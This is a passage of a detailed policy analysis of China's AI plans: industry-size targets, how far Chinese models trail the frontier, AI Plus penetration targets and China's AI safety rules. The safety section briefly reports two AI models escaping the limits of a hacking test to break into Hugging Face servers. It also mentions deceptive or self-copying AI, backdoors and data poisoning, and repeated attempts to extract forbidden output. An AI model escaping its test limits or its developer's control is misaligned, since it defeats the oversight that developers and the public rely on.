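| 2022 | – | – | 171 |
| 2023 | – | 578 | 214 |
| 2024 | – | Over 900 | 270 |
| 2025 | 400 | Over 1,200 | 352 (forecast) |
| 2030 | 1,000 | – | Passed in 2029 (forecast) |

China's AI industry reached three times its 2025 target by CAICT's figures, but fell about 12 percent short by iResearch's narrower count, if iResearch's forecast was right. By that count, the industry may also have missed its 2020 target, since it was worth only 171 billion yuan in 2022.

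CAICT's total is so large mainly because it includes AI applications and infrastructure as well as models. According to TechNode (2025), companies earned 566.5 billion yuan from AI applications in 2024, 309.9 billion from infrastructure, and 31.5 billion from models and the software frameworks for building them. Application revenue grew because of phones, computers and connected cars with AI features. It is unclear how much of such a phone's price CAICT counts.

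The industry would probably have met the target even without phone sales. Applications made up 55 percent of the industry in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). The rest was worth about 540 billion yuan, well above the target of 400 billion.

CAICT also seems to have changed how it measures the industry. It first put the industry at 578 billion yuan in 2023. It later reported that the 2024 total of over 900 billion was 24 percent higher than the year before, which implies about 726 billion for 2023. The difference of about 150 billion yuan reflects either additional sales it found or a wider definition of the industry.

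City governments publish their own totals, which are inconsistent with each other. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the capital's core AI industries at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, which it described as half the national total. That would make the national total about 700 billion. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) reported more than 550 billion yuan for 2025, up by over 30 percent, which implies about 420 billion for 2024. If both cities had used CAICT's definition, they would together have had about 85 percent of the country's AI industry in 2024. That would leave only about 15 percent for everywhere else, including Shenzhen, where Tencent and Huawei are based, and Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based.

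Nobody can check the targets for related industries in the same way. In December 2026 the industry ministry again put the core industry above 1.2 trillion yuan (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026), but it gave no figure for related industries.

Even on the official definition, the 2025 target was a poor forecast. The industry was already worth 303 billion yuan in 2020 and needed to grow by less than 6 percent a year to reach the target of 400 billion, but it grew by about 30 percent a year. The State Council did not raise the target when the first results came in, so by 2021 outsiders could learn almost nothing from it about how large the industry would become.

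### How far Chinese models trailed the frontier

Whether China was "in step" in 2020 depends on the technology. 中国电子报 (2019), a trade newspaper for the electronics industry, reported that Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou all recognised speech with more than 97 percent accuracy, above the industry ministry's target of 96 percent. The newspaper called China's speech recognition internationally leading, but this was in a special issue for the ministry's own annual conference.

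Research output was also strong. *人工智能发展报告 2020* (AI Development Report 2020), from Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, placed China just behind the United States in more than ten fields of AI, including natural language processing. Stanford University's AI Index for 2021 found that in 2020, Chinese papers in AI journals drew more citations than American ones for the first time. American conference papers still drew far more citations than Chinese ones, and AI researchers tend to publish their most important work at conferences.

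China was further behind in large language models, which learn to predict text from large amounts of it. *State of AI Report 2020* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2020) highlighted the rise of OpenAI's GPT-3 and the cost of building ever larger models. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Huawei and a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen presented a Chinese model of similar size, PanGu-α, in April 2021. By that rough measure, China was about a year behind. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Baidu responded with Ernie Bot in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4.

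The gap was much smaller by the second deadline. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its o-series models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores on tests of mathematics and programming, and published both the model and its training method. DeepSeek was four months behind by release date, but the real gap was probably larger because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December.

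A January 2026 report by CAICT, a Chinese government institute, lists nine examples of the world's leading language models, five of them Chinese. It also describes DeepSeek's GRPO as the most widely adopted algorithm worldwide for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. But CAICT wrote that trillion-parameter models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group had not brought a leap comparable to OpenAI's o1, and that Google's Gemini 3 had set a new technical standard.

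China therefore has a good claim to have met the 2025 goal that "some" of its AI should lead the world, though the word "some" made the goal easy to meet. AI was also supposed to be the main driving force of industrial upgrading by then. China has a much weaker claim to have met that goal, because only a little over 30 percent of its larger manufacturers were using AI at the end of 2025.

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. China leads in models that anyone can download and run. The industry ministry still wants breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms, two weaknesses the State Council listed in 2017. According to CAICT, American companies lead the construction of giant computing clusters. One of them, xAI, had installed 230,000 Nvidia chips in its first cluster and planned to put 550,000 chips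 of a more advanced type in the first stage of its second.

The three comparisons suggest that the gap shrank from about a year to several months and has not closed since. They use different tests, so the trend is approximate. Whether China meets its goal of being the "primary" centre of innovation by 2030 could also depend on what officials choose to count. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) credits China with 40 percent of the 3,755 large models released worldwide by July 2025, the most of any country. However, this total counts a minor variation on another developer's model the same as the best model.

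### The technical directions

The State Council organised most of the research around five kinds of "intelligence". The last column of the table is a judgement, in hindsight, of what came closest to each.

| Direction | What the planners meant | Nearest later success |
|---|---|---|
| Big data | Turning masses of data into knowledge and decisions | Large language models |
| Cross-media | Understanding text, images and sound together | Models that handle text, images and video |
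| Swarm | Organising huge numbers of people and machines over the internet | Partly, teams of AI agents |
| Hybrid | Combining human and machine thinking in one system | Partly, AI assistants for programmers |
| Autonomous | Vehicles, drones and robots that act on their own | Robotaxis and drones |

Most of the AI developments that mattered later fit under one of these headings because the headings are so broad. An official could have used them to justify almost any AI project, so the list could hardly have been wrong.

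The phrase "language model" does not appear in the English translation of the plan. Natural language processing does, as the last of eight key technologies, and the planners wanted machines that could understand and write text in many styles, languages and fields. They also put language understanding at the centre of their big-data research. Large language models now do roughly what the planners wanted, but the planners expected to achieve it differently, through research concentrated on grammar, the meanings of words, and "knowledge maps" (more often called knowledge graphs), which are databases that link billions of facts in a network.

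The transformer was only a month old when the plan came out, so it would be unfair to blame the planners for missing it. A better test is a 2020 draft call for research proposals meant to carry out the plan, *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*. It keeps the same five directions and lists 22 projects.

One project was to build a "general language model" from knowledge graphs and graphs of how events lead to one another. Another, on AI safety, was to test networks with about 100 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Two of the six projects on basic theory and the only chip project were about networks modelled on the brain.

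American researchers were also divided in 2020 about whether larger language models would keep improving, so this was a reasonable portfolio at the time. But it did not predict well what Chinese companies would be doing three years later. Brain-inspired computing has remained a priority as research trends have changed. The ministry named it again in December 2026, along with "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. But CAICT reported in January of that year that architecture research was still mainly about improving the transformer.

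The State Council had allowed for this mistake. One of the plan's basic principles was that the market should dominate and companies should choose their own technical routes, so a company could ignore the 22 projects without defying the plan.

### The national champions

The plan names no companies, but in November 2017 the science ministry chose four to run national AI platforms that other firms could use: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. It added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018, and had named 15 companies by the end of 2019. Foreign analysts called them China's national AI champions.

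CAICT's five Chinese examples of leading language models in December 2025 came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu. Of these companies, only Alibaba was among the ministry's 15. The ministry could not have chosen DeepSeek or Moonshot, which were founded in 2023, but ByteDance was already a large company in 2017.

Four of the older champions, Baidu, iFlytek, Alibaba and Tencent, were among the main winners of public tenders for large-model projects in 2024, according to iResearch, along with Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business. iResearch counted about 1,520 contracts awarded through these tenders, worth roughly 6.5 billion yuan in total. State-owned companies and government bodies were the main customers. SenseTime, which grew during the previous wave of AI around face recognition, is not on iResearch's list of main winners. iResearch treats DeepSeek and Moonshot as products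 of the next wave.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, in Beijing. Moonshot's early funding came from venture capital firms and then from larger technology companies, including two of the champions it competes with, Alibaba and Tencent. There is no clear public evidence that either start-up received a large direct state grant or investment before its breakthrough.

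The indirect support is harder to measure. Both companies hired mainly from Chinese universities, which the state funds. Yang had taken part in Wu Dao, an earlier large model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry support. The 2017 plan also called for universities to create AI degrees, but the first students graduated in 2023, too late for those degrees to explain much of DeepSeek's work in 2024. DeepSeek trained its models on American Nvidia chips, so it did not depend on the state's chip programme either.

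State support for DeepSeek became more visible after its success. In February 2025 Liang attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and leading private businesspeople. Local governments and state-owned companies, which had not picked DeepSeek beforehand, became its customers and promoters. iResearch describes them using large models in their own operations that year, with DeepSeek's among the most popular.

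DeepSeek's success is good evidence against the ministry's ability to pick the companies that would succeed, but weaker evidence against the plan as a whole, because the State Council had asked for leading AI companies without naming any. The planners could fairly claim part of the credit if the plan had brought more talent and money into the field, but showing that would require evidence of what happened in the provinces.

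### A cue or a strategy

Sheehan (2018), in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works*, an essay for the American think tank MacroPolo, argues that the central government mainly sets a direction, and provinces and cities decide how to respond. Local officials want results they can show their superiors, so they compete to offer AI companies subsidies, cheap offices and government contracts. Private investors can respond to the plan too, because a start-up backed by a city government is a safer investment. On this reading, the plan worked mainly by showing local officials and investors what the central government wanted.

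The State Council's text contains no budget, which is one important way it fits this view. In it, the State Council tells officials to use existing funds and draw in private money. The local response was also uneven, as Sheehan's account would predict. Deloitte's white paper on China's AI industry describes local governments in different regions racing to build AI business parks, so quickly that some were hollow and short of skilled people. iResearch reports that computing centres in some areas stood idle in 2024, partly because local governments had built them ahead of demand and in the wrong places.

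The main objection is that many investors did not need a cue from Beijing. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), published less than two weeks after the plan, describes a boom already under way, with medium-sized companies showing off self-driving cars and investors busy meeting chatbot start-ups. Local officials may have needed the cue more, because they depended on Beijing for promotion.

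Others think the state was actually carrying out the strategy. Triolo and Goodrich argued in February 2018 that the bureaucracy was mobilising behind an effort much broader than anything the leading companies were doing. *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告（2024）*, a report by the Chinese institute 中国新一代人工智能发展战略研究院, similarly describes an industry built under the guidance of national strategy, but adds that demand for applications drove the industry's growth and that the big platform companies dominated it.

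There is also solid evidence for this view, as officials did more than publish the plan. The State Council put an office in the science ministry in charge of it, created an advisory committee and asked for yearly assessments. The industry ministry wrote its own three-year plan, and the 2020 research call turned the five directions into projects with measurable goals. However, the research programme, the most closely supervised part of the plan, had little visible connection with the models that made Chinese AI famous, which counts against this view.

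The growth figures offer another test. If the plan was driving the industry, growth should have been fastest in the years when ministries and cities were first carrying it out. CAICT's figures run the other way:

| Year | Growth of the core AI industry |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 15% |
| 2023 | 14% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | 40% |

Growth accelerated after ChatGPT and then DeepSeek showed customers what large models could do. In 2024 sales of AI infrastructure grew by 54 percent and sales of applications by 13 percent, as one would expect if companies were rushing to buy computing power for large models. The pandemic held back growth in 2020, and CAICT's changing definition makes the comparison less certain. An American company set off the later boom five years after the State Council published its plan, though the boom was not purely private, because city governments helped to pay for some of the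 computing centres.

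## The AI Plus initiative and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, the State Council issued an "opinion" on AI, which is a directive that lower officials turn into plans of their own. Whereas the 2017 plan had set targets for the size of the AI industry, the State Council (2025) now wanted AI used in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It named this effort "AI Plus". On 13 March 2026, the government published the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, in which it promised to carry out AI Plus in full (CGTN, 2026).

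These two documents set the national direction for AI until 2030. They contain dozens of promises about AI and very few numbers.

### The measurable targets

| Target | Deadline | Starting point | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration of new-generation smart devices and AI agents above 70% | 2027 | None given | AI Plus opinion |
| The same rate above 90% | 2030 | None given | AI Plus opinion |
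| Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP | 2030 | 10.5% in 2024 | Five-year plan |

None of the five-year plan's twenty main indicators mentions AI. The closest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which include electronics, telecommunications and software. The target of 12.5 percent by 2030 is undemanding. The share rose from 7.8 percent in 2020 to 10.5 percent in 2024, or about 0.7 points a year, and needs to rise by only about 0.3 points a year to reach the target.

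The planners were more exact about other equipment. EUCLERA's translation of the outline includes 500,000 base stations for an upgraded 5G network and a million ports for faster fibre connections. State-owned telephone companies will buy most of that equipment, so the government can be fairly sure of reaching those numbers. It set no number for AI chips, computing clusters or models, perhaps because it has less control over them.

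Officials have since added some figures. In November 2026 one of them forecast that six emerging industries would grow from almost 6 trillion yuan of output in 2025 to more than 10 trillion by 2030, or about 11 percent a year, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). The six include chips and robots but not AI software. In *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, ministries promise to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. They are almost certain to meet that target because they choose the enterprises themselves.

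### What the 70 and 90 percent count

The State Council applied the 70 percent figure for 2027 to smart devices and agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user). It called for "broad and deep integration" of AI in the six fields but set no number for them. Many readers have taken the 70 percent as the share of the economy that will use AI by 2027. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, described it as more than 70 percent adoption of AI applications in the six fields.

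The State Council used the same Chinese term for its 2027 and 2030 targets, although the English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. Elsewhere in the opinion, it listed the devices it had in mind: connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. China could therefore make a lot of progress towards 90 percent as people replace their old phones.

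The State Council did not say what the percentage is a share of, which could be people, households, companies or devices sold. The choice can greatly change the result. Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) reports that generative AI had more than 700 million users in China in the first half of 2026, which is about half of the population but more than 60 percent of internet users. It is also unclear whether somebody who owns an AI phone but has never used an agent would count.

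Local officials have had to work with this definition. Chongqing, for example, a southwestern city of more than 30 million people, promised in December 2025 to pass 70 percent by 2026 and 80 percent by 2027, ahead of the national schedule (*推动"人工智能+"行动方案*, 2025). In July 2026 its AI plan adopted the national target of 90 percent for 2030 (重庆市人民政府, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, 2026).

That plan has a table of thirteen indicators. It gives 2025 figures for nine of them, such as the number of AI companies (392), but only a dash for the penetration rate. Officials also promised to set up a system of statistics for the "intelligent economy" in line with national arrangements. So seven months after promising 70 percent, the city had not published a starting figure and was still planning how to collect the data. The penetration rate target is also non-binding, and the only binding AI targets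 in the table concern illegal material in training data and the acceptability of model outputs.

### The planning commission's 80 percent

On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported a National Development and Reform Commission figure that put AI penetration in China's "key industries" above 80 percent. If the figure measured the same thing as the State Council's targets, China would have met the 2027 goal a year early and would be most of the way to the 2030 goal.

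The commission's figure describes industries, while the State Council's rate covers devices and agents, so the two almost certainly measure different things. Xinhua did not report which industries are "key" or what a company has to do to be counted. Two days later Economic Daily published much lower figures for manufacturers with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan, the usual threshold in Chinese industrial statistics.

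| Measure in 2026 | Rate |
|---|---|
| AI penetration in "key industries" | Over 80% |
| AI use in "key scenarios" at larger manufacturers | 34.2% |
| Larger manufacturers using AI | Over 30% |
| Larger manufacturers using large AI models | 10.6% |

These figures can all be correct. Suppose a country has ten key industries with 100 firms each, and every firm has ten main tasks. In each of eight industries, 40 firms use AI for two of their tasks. No firm in the other two industries uses it.

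| Way of counting (invented example) | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industries where any firm uses AI | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Firms that use AI | 320 of 1,000 | 32% |
| Tasks that firms do with AI | 640 of 10,000 | 6.4% |

An official who wanted a high figure could publish 80 percent without lying. A different method could also produce that figure, for example if the commission gave more weight to large firms and those firms had adopted AI earliest.

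The standard for counting a manufacturer as an AI user is just as unclear. A factory that installed a camera to spot scratched parts in 2019 might count the same as one where AI agents plan the production schedule. Thirty percent of manufacturers use AI and 10.6 percent use large models, which suggests that about two-thirds of the adopters have only older kinds of AI.

Chinese experts describe AI adoption as far from complete. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that the main obstacles to large-scale adoption in factories were costs, strict demands for data and reliability, and the variety of production lines, rather than the models themselves. Zhu Keli, the head of a Chinese economic research institute, told Xinhua that many applications had until recently remained sample projects. He expects large-scale use to begin between 2026 and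 2030. The 80 percent figure is therefore poor evidence of how much Chinese companies use AI, and the 10.6 percent figure is probably the best of these numbers for a forecaster to follow.

### Frontier research, general AI and automated science

In the outline, planners promise high-performance AI chips, better model designs, and research on making a model's decisions easier to interpret. They also want more efficient ways to train and run models, which would help China because it has trouble buying advanced chips. They name several technologies for companies to develop, including agents and AI for robots.

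General AI, often called AGI, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The outline mentions it in one short phrase in the chapter on models. In EUCLERA's English version, China will be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese original has no word for "actively", and planners promise only to explore development paths. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated the draft in the same plain way.

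According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the plan's outline is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The passage on models in the State Council's AI Plus opinion, issued seven months earlier, does not mention it.

Planners use much stronger language about other technologies. They promise "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. They do want to "build" a brain-inspired general intelligence system, but they list it under brain science.

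The plans are more definite about automated science. The State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries, and both documents call for large models trained for science and for high-quality scientific data. At a press conference in late September 2026, the science minister, Yin Hejun, included "AI scientist" platforms among the country's research priorities, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy* (2026). Chongqing's officials, who describe the idea more fully, want laboratories where AI works through data and simulations, researchers test the results, and AI then helps analyse the experiment.

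The fields that planners name for this work include quantum technology, life sciences, new materials, new energy and 6G mobile networks, but not AI research. Neither document sets a target for using AI to speed up AI development, which some foreign forecasters worry will happen soon. The lists are only examples, though, and Chinese companies need no plan to try it.

### Racing for general AI or spreading what exists

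According to Trivium China, American policymakers are still hotly debating whether China is racing the United States to AGI or mainly wants diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy after its invention. Beijing's aim affects how much it would spend on the largest models and how it would react if an American company reached AGI first.

Much of the evidence for diffusion comes from how officials describe their own priorities. In November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission said that practical use should drive technical innovation, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全"人工智能+"政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). The commission wants to begin with mining, work at height and disaster relief, where jobs are dangerous or exhausting. It also claims that China leads the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of AI use, according to CCTV's *"十五五"时期我国将深化拓展"人工智能+"行动* (2026), but this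 claim does not cover how capable the best models are.

Chinese analysts present this as a deliberate difference from the United States. Li Shupin, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, told Economic Daily that Americans concentrate on basic breakthroughs and rely heavily on a few leading companies, whereas China starts from what industry needs and improves the technology through use. He thinks this gives China something certain to rely on while the technology and foreign relations change quickly. Li has a reason to praise his government's choice, but his remarks are still evidence of how officials want people to see it.

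The most useful evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI may be in the outline's chapter on computing, where planners promise to study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" clusters without giving a size or a date. The American approach to AGI requires enormous clusters, so a government already committed to a race would be more likely to order their construction. Chongqing's officials encourage clusters of 10,000 chips and want research on connecting 100,000, whereas xAI had already put 230,000 in its first cluster.

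Some public institutions do work on general AI. Beijing and Chongqing each have an institute for it. Chongqing's government wants its institute to develop systems that can apply what they learn in one field to another, keep improving through their own learning, and make decisions guided by values. The city is supporting this ambitious definition of general AI with both the institute and a training programme.

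But the same officials want the institute's work used in emergency services, hospitals, schools and transport. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, explained AI Plus in October 2026 through a neighbourhood assistant, an asphalt factory and a system of weather warnings, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). He was hosting a publicity programme, so the examples may not have reflected his research interests. Still, nobody involved seems to have thought that general AI would promote the policy better.

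*China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes policymakers who see a chance to pull ahead in disruptive technologies such as AI. It also reports that Beijing now supports such technologies by creating demand through public procurement and state-owned companies. This account shows why the two views are not mutually exclusive. A hospital that buys an AI system gives its developer money and experience, which the developer may use to build a more general model.

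Secrecy is a better objection to the diffusion view. A secret Chinese AGI project would not appear in the outline, just as the bomb's schedule did not appear in the published Soviet plan of 1946. An AGI project would be harder to hide than a bomb project if it needed hundreds of thousands of scarce chips, but it might need fewer, and the state could quietly help a private company instead.

Judging by the published evidence, the Chinese state is organising the diffusion of AI and wants to keep general AI within reach. This view applies only to the state, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot could race to build general AI even if Beijing did not. A decision to build one of the very large clusters would be a good reason to revise it, especially if planners gave the cluster its own budget.

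### What the planners do not control

The spread of AI depends partly on chips. At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, the kind suited to AI, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. Xinhua did not report the precision of these operations, and a chip can do many more low-precision operations a second than high-precision ones. If the total counts 16-bit operations, it equals the capacity of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. That would be almost ten times as many chips as xAI had in its first cluster.

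A national total, however, is a poor measure of what any one developer can do. Training a large model takes many chips linked by very fast connections, and China's capacity is spread over many sites. Part of it may also be idle, as some centres were in 2024. The total presumably also leaves out the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips they could not import.

The American government has now restricted that arrangement. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms (the law firm Morrison Foerster, "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", November 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times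 article "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (November 2026).

This is the most specific forecast available of how the rule will affect a Chinese developer, but its sources may want to influence the policy, and Moonshot may keep some access if Washington grants licences. Moonshot could also rent more Chinese chips or find more efficient training methods, as DeepSeek did. If the forecast is right, Moonshot would release about one major model a year while its American competitors kept their present pace, and the gap of some months could widen.

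The rule threatens China's frontier models much more than the State Council's targets. Phones and cars with AI features can run small models on their own chips, and many agents can use models that Chinese companies have already released. China could reach 90 percent penetration with models a year or more behind the best American ones. A diffusion target may appeal to China partly because foreign governments can do little to stop China from meeting it.

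Planners cannot order companies and households to use AI well, either. A city's promise of 80 percent does not remove the reasons Yang gave for slow adoption in factories. A state-owned company can buy an AI system to please officials and then hardly use it, and that would still count as a success in the penetration rate. Money is also tighter than in 2017. Boullenois and her colleagues describe slowing growth, weak demand at home and strained public finances, and warn that Beijing may dilute its support by spreading it across too many industries.

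### Predictions for 2027 and 2030

The plans imply the following predictions, if "by 2027" and "by 2030" mean the end of those years. The last column is a judgement of how much an outsider would learn from each result.

| Date | Prediction | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Penetration of smart devices and agents above 70% nationally and 80% in Chongqing | Little, unless officials publish the method |
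| End of 2030 | The same rate above 90% | Little, for the same reason |
| End of 2030 | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP or more | Little about AI, since a slower rise than before would be enough |
| End of 2030 | Output of six emerging industries above 10 trillion yuan | Something about chips and robots, if officials publish separate figures |
| End of 2030 | Computing capacity in Chongqing of 150 EFLOPS, up from 30 in 2025 | A good deal about the supply of chips |

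Officials will very probably announce that China has met the 70 percent target, because they can still choose a definition that makes it true. The 2027 result will deserve some trust if the government publishes its method of measurement and a figure for 2025 or 2026 well before the deadline, but very little if it publishes the method and the result together.

Chongqing's computing target is the hardest to meet just by choosing a favourable definition, although officials could still count older chips or simpler operations. It requires growth of about 38 percent a year for five years. If the city misses it by a wide margin, that would suggest that chips were scarce or that customers did not need them, and rental prices for computing power would help to show which.

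The share of larger manufacturers using large models is a better test of AI Plus than the official rate. The State Council set no target for that share, but it promised broad and deep integration of AI with industry by the end of 2027. The share was 10.6 percent in autumn 2026, and if it is still below 20 percent at the end of 2027, the integration will be hard to call broad.

The plans do not imply a date for general AI, or that a Chinese model will be the best in the world in any particular year. Moonshot's release dates may be more informative about the frontier. If Moonshot loses its foreign computing power and still releases two major models in 2027, the warning in The Business Times will have been too pessimistic.

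## China's official promises on AI safety

In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council also set goals for ethics, law and safety, with the same deadlines as its targets for the industry's size. These goals had no numbers, so anyone judging whether China met them has to decide what counts as a law or as the ability to control AI.

| Target in the 2017 plan | Deadline | What arrived | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
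| Ethical norms, policies and rules in some areas | 2020 | Eight principles for responsible AI (2019); a duty to label AI-made video and audio (January 2020) | Met |
| Initial laws, ethical norms and policies | 2025 | Rules on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels; one AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Met on a generous reading |
| "AI security assessment and control capabilities" | 2025 | Tests of what public chatbots say; gaps in routine testing of the systems themselves | Partly met |
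| More complete laws, norms and policies | 2030 | No general AI law by early December 2026 | Open |

Most of the rules behind the 2025 score came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It regulated recommendation algorithms in March 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI that August, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before a company offers the public a chatbot able to influence public opinion, it must assess and register the chatbot. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to put a visible label on AI-made text, images, audio and video, and a hidden mark in the file.

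Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the 2025 deadline passed. In the new article, the state promises to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. The article places no new duty on developers.

The regulator's own rules rank below laws. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that the state should eventually write registration and safety assessment into higher-ranking legislation to give them more authority.

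The best evidence on the third target comes from Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's data and technology centre, who listed what was still missing in September 2026, nine months after the deadline. He wanted routine professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). These are basic parts of assessing an AI system. China had built a way of assessing AI by 2025, but mainly for one kind of risk.

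### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". A car's seat belt is an *anquan* belt, and the Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage, is the ministry of state *anquan*. DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan renders *anquan* as "safe" where the State Council wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and as "security" in the target for 2025. Both translations are defensible, but an English reader may think of crashes and malfunctions in the first passage and spies in the second, a distinction the State Council did not make.

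The main Chinese document on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has the same translation problem. The Chinese word *anquan* is translated as "safety" in its English title but as "security" in the name of the committee that issued it, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity.

In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing was less worried about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. The 2017 plan supports her reading, because in it the State Council hoped that AI would help keep society stable by letting officials "grasp group cognition and psychological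 changes in a timely manner".

Political control and technical safety sometimes overlap, though. A convincing fake video of a bank run could cause harm, and a censor and a safety engineer would both want to stop it. The useful distinction is between rules about what a model says to the public and rules about what it can do, such as hacking, helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

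### What a chatbot must pass

China's binding rules mostly govern what a model says. In February 2024, the cybersecurity committee issued a technical standard that explains how to test a chatbot. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. A company must test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

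That pass mark is unsuitable for dangerous capabilities. A model that gives an unacceptable answer 8 percent of the time would almost certainly pass. If each attempt independently had that 8 percent chance of success, someone who asked for the same forbidden thing 30 times would have about a 92 percent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.92³⁰). A few offensive answers among a thousand are a nuisance, but one correct recipe for a nerve agent could be enough for an attack.

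In the same standard, the committee advised developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

The registration system also leaves out models that a company has not offered to the public. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped the limits of a hacking test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. China's generative AI rules would not require a Chinese company to register an unreleased model before running the same test.

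The committee covers more of these risks in its Framework, and has published a new version every September since 2024. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explained the changes in a 央视新闻 interview (2026), *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*. The first version focused on flaws in AI systems and risks from their use. The second added effects on jobs and ethics, and the third treats agents and robots separately because their actions can affect the physical world.

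In the preface to the third version, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help make better models. It wants people to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. This concern is unrelated to censorship. However, the committee introduces its principles by calling the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority" and risk prevention the starting point and aim of governance.

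The Framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Wen expects regulators to judge companies against it when supervising them, which would give it some force. Outsiders can't easily check whether regulators do this.

### The law that officials keep hurrying

A general AI law would be the clearest way to make such guidance binding. Officials have been promising one since 2023.

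| Date | Official position on a general AI law |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council plans to send a draft to the legislature |
| May 2024 | State Council repeats the plan |
| May 2025 | State Council drops the draft from its list and promises to advance legislation on AI's "healthy development" |
| March 2026 | Justice minister promises faster research on AI legislation |
| May 2026 | State Council promises to speed up "comprehensive" legislation; the legislature will review it "as circumstances allow" |
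| July 2026 | Planning commission promises to speed up the law |
| October 2026 | Central cyberspace commission lists AI among the basic laws to advance |
| 3 November 2026 | Planning commission again promises to speed up the law |

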